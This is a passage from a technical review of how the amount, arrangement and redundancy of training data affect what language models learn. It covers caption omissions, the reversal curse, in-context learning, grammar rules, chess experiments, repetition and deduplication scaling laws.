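Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on collections of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion captioned images. Increasing the model size, the data or both did not improve performance on spatial relations or time. The error rate on negation fell slightly but stayed around 87%. Counting improved steadily but slowly.

They extended these trends to estimate how much more computing, which covers both model size and training data, OpenCLIP would need to match people. Their estimate for counting was several orders of magnitude more. For negation, they call the amount "intractable" and give no figure. They caution that scaling laws are only hypotheses and could fail at much larger scales.

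The target also makes these estimates look unnecessarily bad. People scored 100%, so matching them requires zero error, which a power law never quite reaches. By this standard, almost any skill that improves along a power law would seem to need an impossible amount of data. Forecasts for grammar also went badly wrong when researchers extended a flat stretch of a curve. The measured trends are better evidence than the extrapolation, since going from 80 million to 2 billion images did not visibly improve two of the four skills.

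Captions from other languages didn't help much either. Kamath and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model trained partly on captions translated into English. Compared with a model of the same size trained only on captions originally in English, it scored lower on counting (23% against 43%), spatial relations and time, and slightly higher on negation (15.5% against 11.5%). They conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. One model is weak evidence for that, especially as the counting test used English-captioned pictures from LAION, which gave the English-only model an advantage.

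The closed models show that these skills can be learned. But their developers keep the training data secret, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the improvement came from more captions, better captions or post-training. The scores are consistent with the narrower claim that more ordinary web captions would not have given OpenCLIP these skills.

### Asking for the missing information

If writers omit information because nobody needs it, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photos under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and the fourth asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows the percentage of captions that included each kind.

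| Instructions | Spatial | Counts | Negation | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO (no request for these kinds) | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (counts and positions) | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (counts and positions) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions (all four) | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Caption writers mostly included only what the instructions asked for. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the COCO instructions on 50 photos and required at least 50 words per caption, counts and spatial relations became about twice as common, but no caption contained negation or described an order in time. This shows that more text of the same kind can still omit the same information.

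Generating captions with another model may not solve the problem. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data under instructions to mention counts and positions, but many of its counts were wrong, and it sometimes confused left and right.

The evidence that better captions produce better models is weaker. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions written to their instructions. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples, 7% of which involved counting, raised it to 50.7%. The difference of 3.7 points is about 19 of the 507 test pictures. The extra counting examples came from an existing set of counting questions rather than from the new captions, and nobody has yet trained a large model on captions collected this way.

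### The argument that text cannot teach meaning

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the stronger argument that text would be insufficient even if writers left nothing out. It defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only to predict text is given the expressions but never what they refer to, so the paper concludes that it cannot learn this relation, however much text it is trained on.

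Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and reads the messages of two English speakers. It becomes very good at predicting their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other speaker asks for help building a weapon from sticks to fend off a bear, it cannot give useful advice because it does not know what sticks or bears are. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar question, it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

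"Climbing towards NLU" makes the same argument about code. A model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but never shown what any of them does when it runs, should be unable to work out a program's output.

An obvious objection is that published code includes tests. In Python, a programmer might write:

x = 3
assert x == 3

The second line is an assertion, which stops the program if its two sides are not equal. Programmers usually write assertions that they expect to hold, so a model could learn from many such lines that "=" gives a variable a value. Bender and Koller accept that tests provide some information about meaning, but argue that a learner could use it only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret tests.

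### What assertions can and cannot teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this dispute mathematically. Its hypothetical learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always receives a correct answer. After a finite number of queries, the learner must assign each expression a representation. A second program, which cannot make queries, must then be able to determine from the representations whether two expressions are equal in any given context.

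The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the first string equal to it. "2+2" and "1+3" both get the representation for "4", so the second program can determine that they are equal.

A learner can fail to work out what expressions mean if their values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of small Python-like languages, each with its own hidden number M, which may be infinite. A function checks whether a number n is less than M, and the learner has to work out when the result equals True. Suppose the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes. M could still be 1,001 or infinite, and the answer for n = 1,001 would differ between the two. However many questions the learner asks, it still can't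 rule out a finite M larger than every number it has tried.

This proof is much narrower than the claim that text cannot teach meaning. It requires the learner to be right about every possible n. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find out all it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. They also say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

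The proof is also not specific to text. A learner that could run these programs would see only whether n is less than M for the values it tried, which is the same information the assertions give. No finite number of runs could rule out a larger M. The obstacle is drawing a conclusion about infinitely many cases from finitely many examples, and experience of the world does not remove it.

### Real writers and current models

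Real programmers also write much more than assertions. They define their constants, explain their code in comments, and post error messages and outputs when they ask for help. Some of this text states directly what a program does.

Omissions can also be informative. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes a theory in which speakers avoid redundancy. Someone who has written "I have a poodle" would rarely add "I have a dog", because the first sentence implies the second. A model that predicted such text perfectly could use these gaps to infer which sentences imply others. But the theory assumes idealised speakers, and real people repeat themselves and state what is already implied, so neither this encouraging result nor the impossibility proof applies directly to ordinary text.

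The colour tests are more direct evidence, because GPT-3 and PaLM learned typical colours from text alone. A defender of Bender and Koller could reply that matching "banana" with "yellow" only relates one word to another, and that the model still doesn't know what yellow looks like. That may be true, but the claim then becomes much harder to test and no longer predicts that a text-only model will get such questions wrong.

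Newer models succeed at tasks close to the original examples. In the 2024 tests, o1 chose the right spatial description for 98% of pictures, and 94% of the programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in the security tests worked. These successes do not refute the strict claim, because such models learn from images and post-training as well as from plain text. Bender and Koller say that a model could learn meaning from data that connects language to something else, so their argument limits only what more plain text can teach. For code, developers can easily supply that connection by running a program and recording what it does.

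## How the arrangement of data decides what is learned

A model can fail to learn something even when its corpus contains it, because of the order, grouping or variety of the text. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that rearrange a fixed amount of data, or that vary amount and arrangement separately.

### Facts that models learn in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name always before the description for some facts and always after it for others. They then asked the model questions in both directions.

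| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the opposite order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder than a name to reproduce exactly. The zeros are more informative. When a model had only seen the name first and was asked a question containing the description, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Neither larger models nor models trained on 40,000 examples instead of 3,000 did better. Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in models trained from scratch.

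Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in their prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts. A model reads from left to right. In the sentence about Barrington, it has to predict her name before it has seen the film's title, and then the title given her name. Training therefore reduces this sum:

surprise = −log p(name) − log p(description | name)

The reverse question depends on p(name | description), which does not appear in the sum. Bayes' rule would supply it:

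p(name | description) = p(name) × p(description | name) / p(description)

But a network does not automatically apply this rule to what it has learned. It can use different weights for each direction, and training on the forward sentence adjusts only the forward ones. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer. After training on forward facts alone, the model gives every candidate name the same score on the reverse question. The proof covers the limit of unlimited training, so more passes over the same facts would not break the tie.

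Seeing other facts in both orders is also not enough to teach a model to reverse a fact it has seen in only one. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts, 99% of which appeared in both directions. Models trained on next-token prediction still gave almost no correct reverse answers for the 200 facts that appeared only forwards. A model should not reverse every statement, however. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B": every poodle is a dog, but not every dog is a poodle.

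Common facts usually appear in both orders in real corpora, which hides the problem, but rare facts may not. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. Texts that mention Tom Cruise's mother, for example, are mostly about him. More ordinary text helps with such a fact only if some of it puts the parent first.

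### Reversed and reworded text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, added a copy of each training text with the words in reverse order but the names intact. A sentence that began with "Cruise" and ended with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" also appeared in reverse, so the model had to predict the son's name after seeing his mother's. On an artificial task, this raised accuracy on unseen reversals from 0% to 100%. Reversing the words inside names too gave 96% accuracy for two-word names but only 2% for five-word names.

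The gain was much smaller in ordinary pretraining. Given a parent's name, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with reversed text named the celebrity child 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained normally with the same computing power. This was a weak version of the method, because only 5% of the reversed text kept names intact.

Ma and colleagues found that sentences with no new information can also help. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 invented couples. Adding statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" raised accuracy on reverse questions from about 0% to about 50%, but adding "The name of Alice is Alice" had no effect. Accuracy also varied with the names used, from nearly 100% for single-token numbers to 10% for names three tokens long.

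Rewording training data can involve more than reversing its statements. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models often draw broader conclusions from text in their prompt than from the same text in training. Adding the conclusions they drew from prompts to the training data improved what they learned from it.

Changing the training objective can have the same effect as changing the text. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words, so the models sometimes had to predict the first-named person from what followed. Depending on the model and method, this raised reverse accuracy on invented celebrities to 45% or 86%. When the researchers never hid the first-named person, accuracy fell to 0%. Inside the successful models, a fact and its reverse looked like separate entries, so the models had apparently learned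 each fact twice instead of learning that the relation works both ways.

Newer models show a milder version of the problem. Calderon and colleagues found that recent models recalled facts less reliably when a question reversed the order of the source text, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could still answer in both directions for most facts. Reasoning before answering especially helped with reverse questions. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. The facts came from Wikipedia, and other pages may well state many of them in the opposite order, so this test cannot show whether the newer models have overcome the original failure.

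### Words that come in bursts

Arrangement also affects whether a model develops in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without changing its parameters. Ordinary text may encourage this ability because words come in bursts. A surname might appear a dozen times in one article and not at all in the next thousand.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with handwritten characters in place of words. Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, then one more character whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In a "bursty" sequence, the last character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the model could either remember its label from earlier training or copy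 it from the sequence. In the remaining sequences, the researchers picked characters at random.

They then tested the models on two unfamiliar characters, with four examples of each and randomly assigned labels, so the models had to rely on the examples rather than memory. The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the better the models did on this test, and the worse they did at recalling labels from memory. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, even though each character then appeared less often. When a label is useful in the current sequence but rarely needed again, looking it up in that sequence is easier than memorising it.

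Language models need both to memorise training data and to learn new things from a prompt. When all characters were equally common, Chan and colleagues' models never kept both abilities. When the frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of about 1, roughly as in natural languages, a single model memorised the most common characters and still learned new ones from its prompt. The long tail of rare items that makes facts hard to memorise seems to help models learn from context. Recurrent networks of the same size did not develop in-context learning from these sequences, so this arrangement of data works only with a suitable architecture.

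Later work extends this to text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. Their formation depended on the probability that a token recurs within the context and the probability that the same token follows it again. The paper speculates that both must be at least roughly 0.1 to 0.2. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), earlier experiments without bursts, rare tokens and variation within each class produced in-context learning only after much more training, or never.

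### Enough different tasks

If the training tasks are too few, a larger dataset can make in-context learning worse. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, showed this with a simple numerical problem. Each training sequence had a hidden rule consisting of eight weights:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

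The model was given examples of x and y and had to predict the next y. It could either memorise every rule in the training set and work out which one fitted the examples, or estimate the rule's weights directly. Memorising gives the lowest possible training loss, but only direct estimation works for a new rule.

Raventós and colleagues varied the number of rules, then increased the training sequences from 128 million to 512 million without changing the rules. The extra data made the models better on new rules only when the number of training rules was above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, even though memorising would still have given a lower training loss. Below that threshold, the extra data pushed the models towards memorising and made them worse on new rules.

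A smaller model had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, and training it four times as long did not change that threshold. The larger model may need more variety because it can memorise more rules.

Later work supports the effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it "very robust" in several settings, including drawing balls from urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the threshold persists when the training tasks are related. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) used a mathematical model simple enough to analyse exactly, and found that test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

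The range of tasks in the training data matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on rules from a limited range of directions. With many rules from a narrow range, the models could solve new rules inside the range but not outside it. They generalised fully only once the range reached an angle of about 120°, and adding layers did not lower that figure.

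None of these thresholds gives a number for language. As Raventós and colleagues note, it is unclear how to divide a corpus of ordinary text into tasks, let alone count them.

### Nested sentences and grammar rules

Sometimes two rules fit the training data equally well, and other text determines which one a model learns. A speaker can turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, which here are the same word, "does". The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

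Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers only on questions where both rules work, along with statements that the model had to copy. They changed only the statements. Some were nested, with one clause interrupting another, as in the example about singing. In the rest, the extra clause came at the end.

Every model scored 100% on new ambiguous questions. But when tested on questions where the rules give different answers, none of the 50 training runs without nested statements had learned the correct rule. When all the copied statements were nested, most runs learned it, although their training included no question that required it.

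Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome unpredictable. Qin and colleagues kept each dataset at 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements and trained models from different random starting points. Runs that settled on a rule scored near 100% or 0%, while others kept swinging between the two. The average across runs might be 50% even if no single model scored close to that. Similar competition between rules may explain some of the large random differences between models on grammar tests.

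The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When trained on the same number of statements, all of them nested, models memorised the structures if there were fewer than 5, behaved erratically with 5 to 20, and reliably learned the rule with 50 or more.

The effect is much weaker in natural text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia in one language, then on 50 million tokens of English. They removed English sentences that show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. The table gives accuracy on English agreement, where guessing scores 50%.

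| First language | Without informative sentences | With informative sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Even within English, the informative sentences added only 5.5 points. That gain disappeared when the researchers gave the same English words different token IDs in the two stages, so the models had not learned a rule they could apply to any vocabulary. On a smaller set of naturally occurring sentences, the German evidence slightly lowered accuracy.

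A different design can make a model less dependent on such sentences. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers with a built-in stack, a form of memory suited to nested structures, favour hierarchical rules much more strongly than standard transformers do, though the results vary between tasks.

### What chess models learned without examples

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the importance of specific examples. Marosi and Antal trained transformers on records of chess games, with one token per move. A player whose king is under attack, or in check, must move the king, block the attack or capture the attacker. For some models, Marosi and Antal kept these replies in the text but removed them from the training loss, so the models read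 the replies but were never trained to predict them.

The comparison uses models with the same background loss, which is the loss on everything outside the removed targets. Any difference should then come from the missing signal and not from general chess ability. The table shows results for models with 64 million parameters.

| Positions in check | No signal on replies | Full training |
| --- | --- | --- |
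| Top-ranked legal reply was the move played | 64% | 68% |
| Probability given to moves that ignore the check | 48% | 2% |

A random legal reply would match the player's move 30% of the time. The model had therefore learned almost everything about which legal replies are good from the rest of the game. But it had not learned that it must reply to the check, and it gave about half its probability to illegal moves.

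The models might have learned something from the replies, so Marosi and Antal also trained models on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models' top-ranked legal reply matched the move played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models.

Specific examples quickly taught models what they were missing, but the gains were narrow. When replies to check in chess became part of the loss, training on the first million tokens shifted a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignore the check, but didn't change how it ranked the legal replies. In another experiment, a smaller model trained on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. Its probability of a legal move rose from 57% to 90% in other knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% where blocking was the only legal reply.

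Marosi and Antal describe the trade-off between general and specific data with a formula. Let f be the share of a skill's own examples that stay in the loss, and let the odds be the probability of a legal reply divided by that of a move that leaves the king under attack. At a given background loss:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 with all the examples and 1 to 1 with none. Keeping a tenth of the examples gives odds of 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.8 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. The first tenth of the examples raises the probability from 50% to 92%, and the other nine tenths raise it only to 99%. Returns on examples of a single skill can diminish this steeply because general data has already taught part of the skill.

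The formula closely predicted the results for chess and for the recall of capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter text model. It was less accurate for other skills unless the researchers fitted extra parameters. As the chess models improved, the rest of the corpus became less of a substitute for a skill's own examples. Its contribution fell from about 15% of what those examples added to about 1.5%.

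Substitution was also incomplete for code. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3% of the usual amount of Rust predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model with the full amount and the same background loss. On a set of Rust programming tasks, 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45% of the other model's.

### When arrangement fixes an outcome and when it delays it

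The chess results are compatible with the reversal curse because the two experiments withheld different things. Ordinary chess moves train a model to keep track of the pieces and judge a position, which it also needs to do when choosing how to respond to check. But sentences that always put the name first never train a model to find a name from a description. General progress can make up for missing examples only if other text trains the same skills.

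A poor arrangement of data only delays a behaviour if the corpus indirectly trains the knowledge behind it, or contains a few useful examples that become more numerous as the corpus grows. The arrangement fixes the outcome if more of the same text does not push the model to change. For example, a model that sees facts stated in only one direction can answer the reverse question only by chance, and training questions that fit both the right and wrong grammar rules never penalise the wrong one. If there are too few tasks, more text rewards memorising. Even in these cases, the outcome is fixed only for a particular model design and training objective, as models trained to fill in hidden words demonstrate.

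Average loss is a poor guide to whether a model needs more text or differently arranged text, since Qin and colleagues' models all looked perfect on familiar questions. If the behaviour of interest improves steadily as the corpus grows, more of the same text may be enough. If it stays flat, testing a small batch of rearranged text next takes far fewer resources than training on a corpus ten times larger, as about 30 targeted sentences showed for one English construction.

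## Repeated, redundant and better-chosen data

A corpus can contain much less information than its token count suggests. A web crawl may collect the same press release from dozens of sites and the same function from every project that copied it. Most developers remove exact and near-duplicate documents. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that these methods work on whole documents, although much duplication consists of passages shared by otherwise different documents, such as templates, quotations and copied code. Paraphrases and translations are even harder to detect, because they may share few words with the original.

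Developers also repeat text deliberately when they run short of new text.

### The 2023 repetition law

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. They kept the usual scaling law but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

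U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Each repeat is worth a little less than the one before. Four passes over 1 billion tokens are worth about 3.7 billion new tokens, 16 passes are worth about 10.5 billion, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 billion.

In the largest comparison in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models", a model trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens for a single pass.

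At the other end of the range, the formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with more passes, as some of the models in the study did, because D′ can level off but never fall. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that the 2023 fit left out most of those runs.

### What a repeated token is worth

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly instead of inferring it from a fitted law. Suppose a model makes four passes over 1 billion tokens and ends with the same loss as a model that read 3.4 billion different tokens once. The 3 billion repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 2.4 billion new ones would have, so each was worth 0.8 of a new token on average.

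In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a second pass over the data was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. Later passes lost value faster than the 2023 formula predicts. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. The 2023 formula predicts about 25. The two sets of results come from different training methods, and Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, a common safeguard against memorising, so their numbers may understate the value of repeated data in a well-tuned run.

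They also found a simple rule for the extra loss compared with the same amount of new text, in bits per byte:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = R × N/U

N is the number of parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters trained for four passes over 5 billion tokens has z = 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.012. Doubling the model's size without adding text doubles z and slightly more than doubles the extra loss.

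With the corpus fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed near 4 at every model size. This difference explains why studies had disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition.

Repetition worked less well for code than for prose. In those proportional runs, 12 passes over web text still gave a lower loss than one pass, but 12 passes over GitHub code gave a loss 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte higher than one pass. Chai and Xiong relate this to code's lower entropy.

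Training on each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass through the data, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Splitting the same words into tokens differently on each pass cut the rise in loss between 4 and 16 passes from 0.218 to 0.054, but did slight harm at four passes or fewer.

### When only part of the corpus repeats

In accidental duplication, most documents appear once and a few appear hundreds of times. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) imitated this by drawing 90% of the training tokens from new documents and 10% from a pool of repeated ones. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the pool, so documents in a smaller pool were repeated more often.

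Repetition did the most harm when the repeated pool was medium-sized. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. A larger pool with few repeats behaves almost like new text. A tiny pool probably takes little capacity to memorise, whereas a medium-sized one takes a lot and is still small enough to be worth memorising. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the same peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated examples, so it is not specific to transformers.

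The loss rose by between 1% and 4.2% at the worst point, which is less damage than the title suggests. But loss falls so slowly with scale that even small increases take a lot of compute to undo. In the worst case, the repeats set the largest model back as much as wasting a third of its compute would have, although training on them used only a tenth. Deleting the repeated documents without replacing them would probably have been better. The estimate of a third is uncertain because it comes from a curve fitted to six runs.

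### Paraphrases and translations

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model. They compared the parameter changes that a document and its translation would each cause in training. In weak models, the two changes were no more alike than those from unrelated English documents, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike. What a stronger model learns from the two documents therefore overlaps more.

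Their theory turns this into an effective number of documents:

effective documents = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the training signal that comes from meaning rather than wording. Suppose 10 million documents express 1 million distinct meanings. If ρ is 0.1, the documents count as about 5 million. If a stronger model has a ρ of 0.5, they count as only 1.7 million.

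Large corpora also seem to contain more texts with nearly the same meaning than small samples suggest. Kazdan and colleagues represented 192 million educational web pages as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together. In samples of more than about 10 million pages, the distance from a page to its nearest neighbour shrank faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples.

The evidence that paraphrased repeats harm training is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise paraphrases well, so they used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. The harm was greater for larger models, but these were also trained on more text from the same fixed pool, which meant more repeats. Rewording can also teach models something new. In the experiments on the reversal curse, restating a fact in the opposite order let models answer questions they could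 not have answered from any number of identical copies.

### Learning more from the same text

The limits on repetition depend partly on how developers train models. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. With standard settings, extra passes over the data and extra parameters both eventually made the model worse, and the lowest loss was 3.75 nats.

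They then raised the weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at each update and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss now kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, which the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. That limit is an extrapolation, but five models that were actually trained and averaged did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

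Another option is to change the kind of model. A diffusion language model learns to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, instead of always predicting the next one. Each pass hides a different set of tokens, so the model has new predictions to make from the same text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. Another diffusion model, with 1 billion parameters, was still improving on benchmarks after 480 passes over 1 billion tokens.

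Adding noise to the ordinary models' training helped them but did not close the gap with the diffusion models. However, the ordinary models did better when unique text was plentiful, and diffusion models need much more computing power to train.

Ni and colleagues also found that ordinary models' loss on new text could rise while their benchmark scores held steady or improved, because overconfidence on a few tokens can inflate their average loss. Most of the repetition studies measured only loss, so they may overstate how much repetition harms practical abilities.

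### Dense data

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models* (the published version of *Sub-Scaling Laws*), Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined over 400 models with 20 million to 7 billion parameters to find out why some improve more slowly than the usual power law predicts. They attribute this to redundant data and a poor balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Researchers measured redundancy by grouping documents by similarity and calculating a density from how tightly the documents in each group are packed and how far apart the groups are. Models with 100 million and 800 million parameters improved more slowly on dense data than sparse data. This agrees with the results on duplicates, since a document that closely resembles thousands of others adds little.

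Their mathematical account is less convincing. They write the information gained from n samples of dense data as I₀ × n^(−α), which falls as n grows. Their formula for performance then implies that each added sample makes the model worse, rather than helping less than the one before. They probably meant the expression to represent the gain from each additional sample, not the total.

As the number of training tokens per parameter rose to about 50, extra computing power produced less and less improvement. Beyond 50, the rate of improvement levelled off at a low value. The ordinary scaling law predicts this slowdown for small models, and cleaner text would not remove it.

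### Does better data shift the curve or steepen it?

Better data could lower the multiplier in the scaling law or raise the data exponent. A lower multiplier shifts the curve, so a cleaned corpus might always be as effective as an uncleaned one twice its size. A higher exponent makes the curve steeper, so the advantage of cleaning grows with the size of the corpus.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows in theory that error could fall exponentially with the size of a pruned dataset, given a good enough way to rank examples by how much a model learns from them. In tests on image classifiers, pruning did make error fall faster than a power law.

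In the toy model of the long tail, learning four times as many facts from random text takes eight times as much text, because most of it repeats facts already learned. A perfect selector would keep just enough mentions of each fact to teach it, so four times as many facts would take only four times as much selected text, and the exponent would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The raw collection would still have to grow eightfold to contain enough mentions of the rarer facts, so pruning would save computing power without reducing the need for raw text.

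*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods for selecting data by scoring each example generally fail once they discard 70% or more of it, the range where theory predicts the largest gains.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of a web text corpus by filtering, deduplicating or rewriting it, and trained over 2,000 models on samples of up to 200 billion tokens. They conclude that such changes alter both the multipliers and the exponents in the scaling laws.

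Exact deduplication mostly shifted the curve downward. It removed 17% of the text and cut the data multiplier from 442 to 157, while the exponent fell slightly, from 0.171 to 0.156. With these values, deduplication reduces the data term to about 50% of its original size at 10 billion tokens and 54% at a trillion. The lower exponent would not cancel this advantage until roughly 10³⁰ tokens.

Ardalani and colleagues estimate that exact deduplication reduces the computing power needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100, and that also removing documents that are about 70% similar reduces it by a further factor of 10. Both figures are projections from fitted curves in which halving the removable loss takes around 500 times as much computing power, so a modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in computing power.

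The changes in exponent are harder to trust than the changes in loss. Across the filtered corpora, the multiplier and the exponent rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and the fitted floors ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 for five filtered versions of the same crawl. Some of this may be real, but it could also be that several sets of constants fit the runs about equally well, as with the 2022 formula.

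Kim and colleagues changed the training method rather than the text, but their results also point to a shift. Their three methods had data exponents between 0.23 and 0.24, so the saving in text should stay about the same as the corpus grows. They tested only four corpus sizes, the largest with 1.6 billion tokens.

Filters that look sensible don't always help. Ardalani and colleagues tried keeping only pages that many other pages link to, and this worked no better than using the unfiltered text. The ranking of filters also changed with scale, so the best filter in a small experiment can be a poor choice in a large one. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that filtering helped mainly when the original text was noisy. They also found that when text was scarce, adding Python code had the same effect as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests in ordinary language.

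### Synthetic text

Text written by a model can add tokens without adding much information. When Kazdan and colleagues repeated their nearest-neighbour measurement on a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, the excess of near-equivalents appeared at about a tenth of the corpus size at which it appeared in web text. Models also tend to leave out rare facts and phrasings when they generate text.

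Ardalani and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages as questions and answers, then trained models on the rewritten text, the original text, or a mixture of the two. For a test on general text, the table shows their fitted data exponents and floors, along with the data term calculated from their constants. The column for 10 trillion tokens is an extrapolation.

| Training text | Data exponent | Data term at 100 billion tokens | Data term at 10 trillion | Floor |
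| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web text only | 0.321 | 1.24 | 0.28 | 1.42 |
| One third rewritten | 0.341 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 1.41 |
| Two thirds rewritten | 0.337 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 1.53 |
| Rewritten only | 0.291 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.43 |
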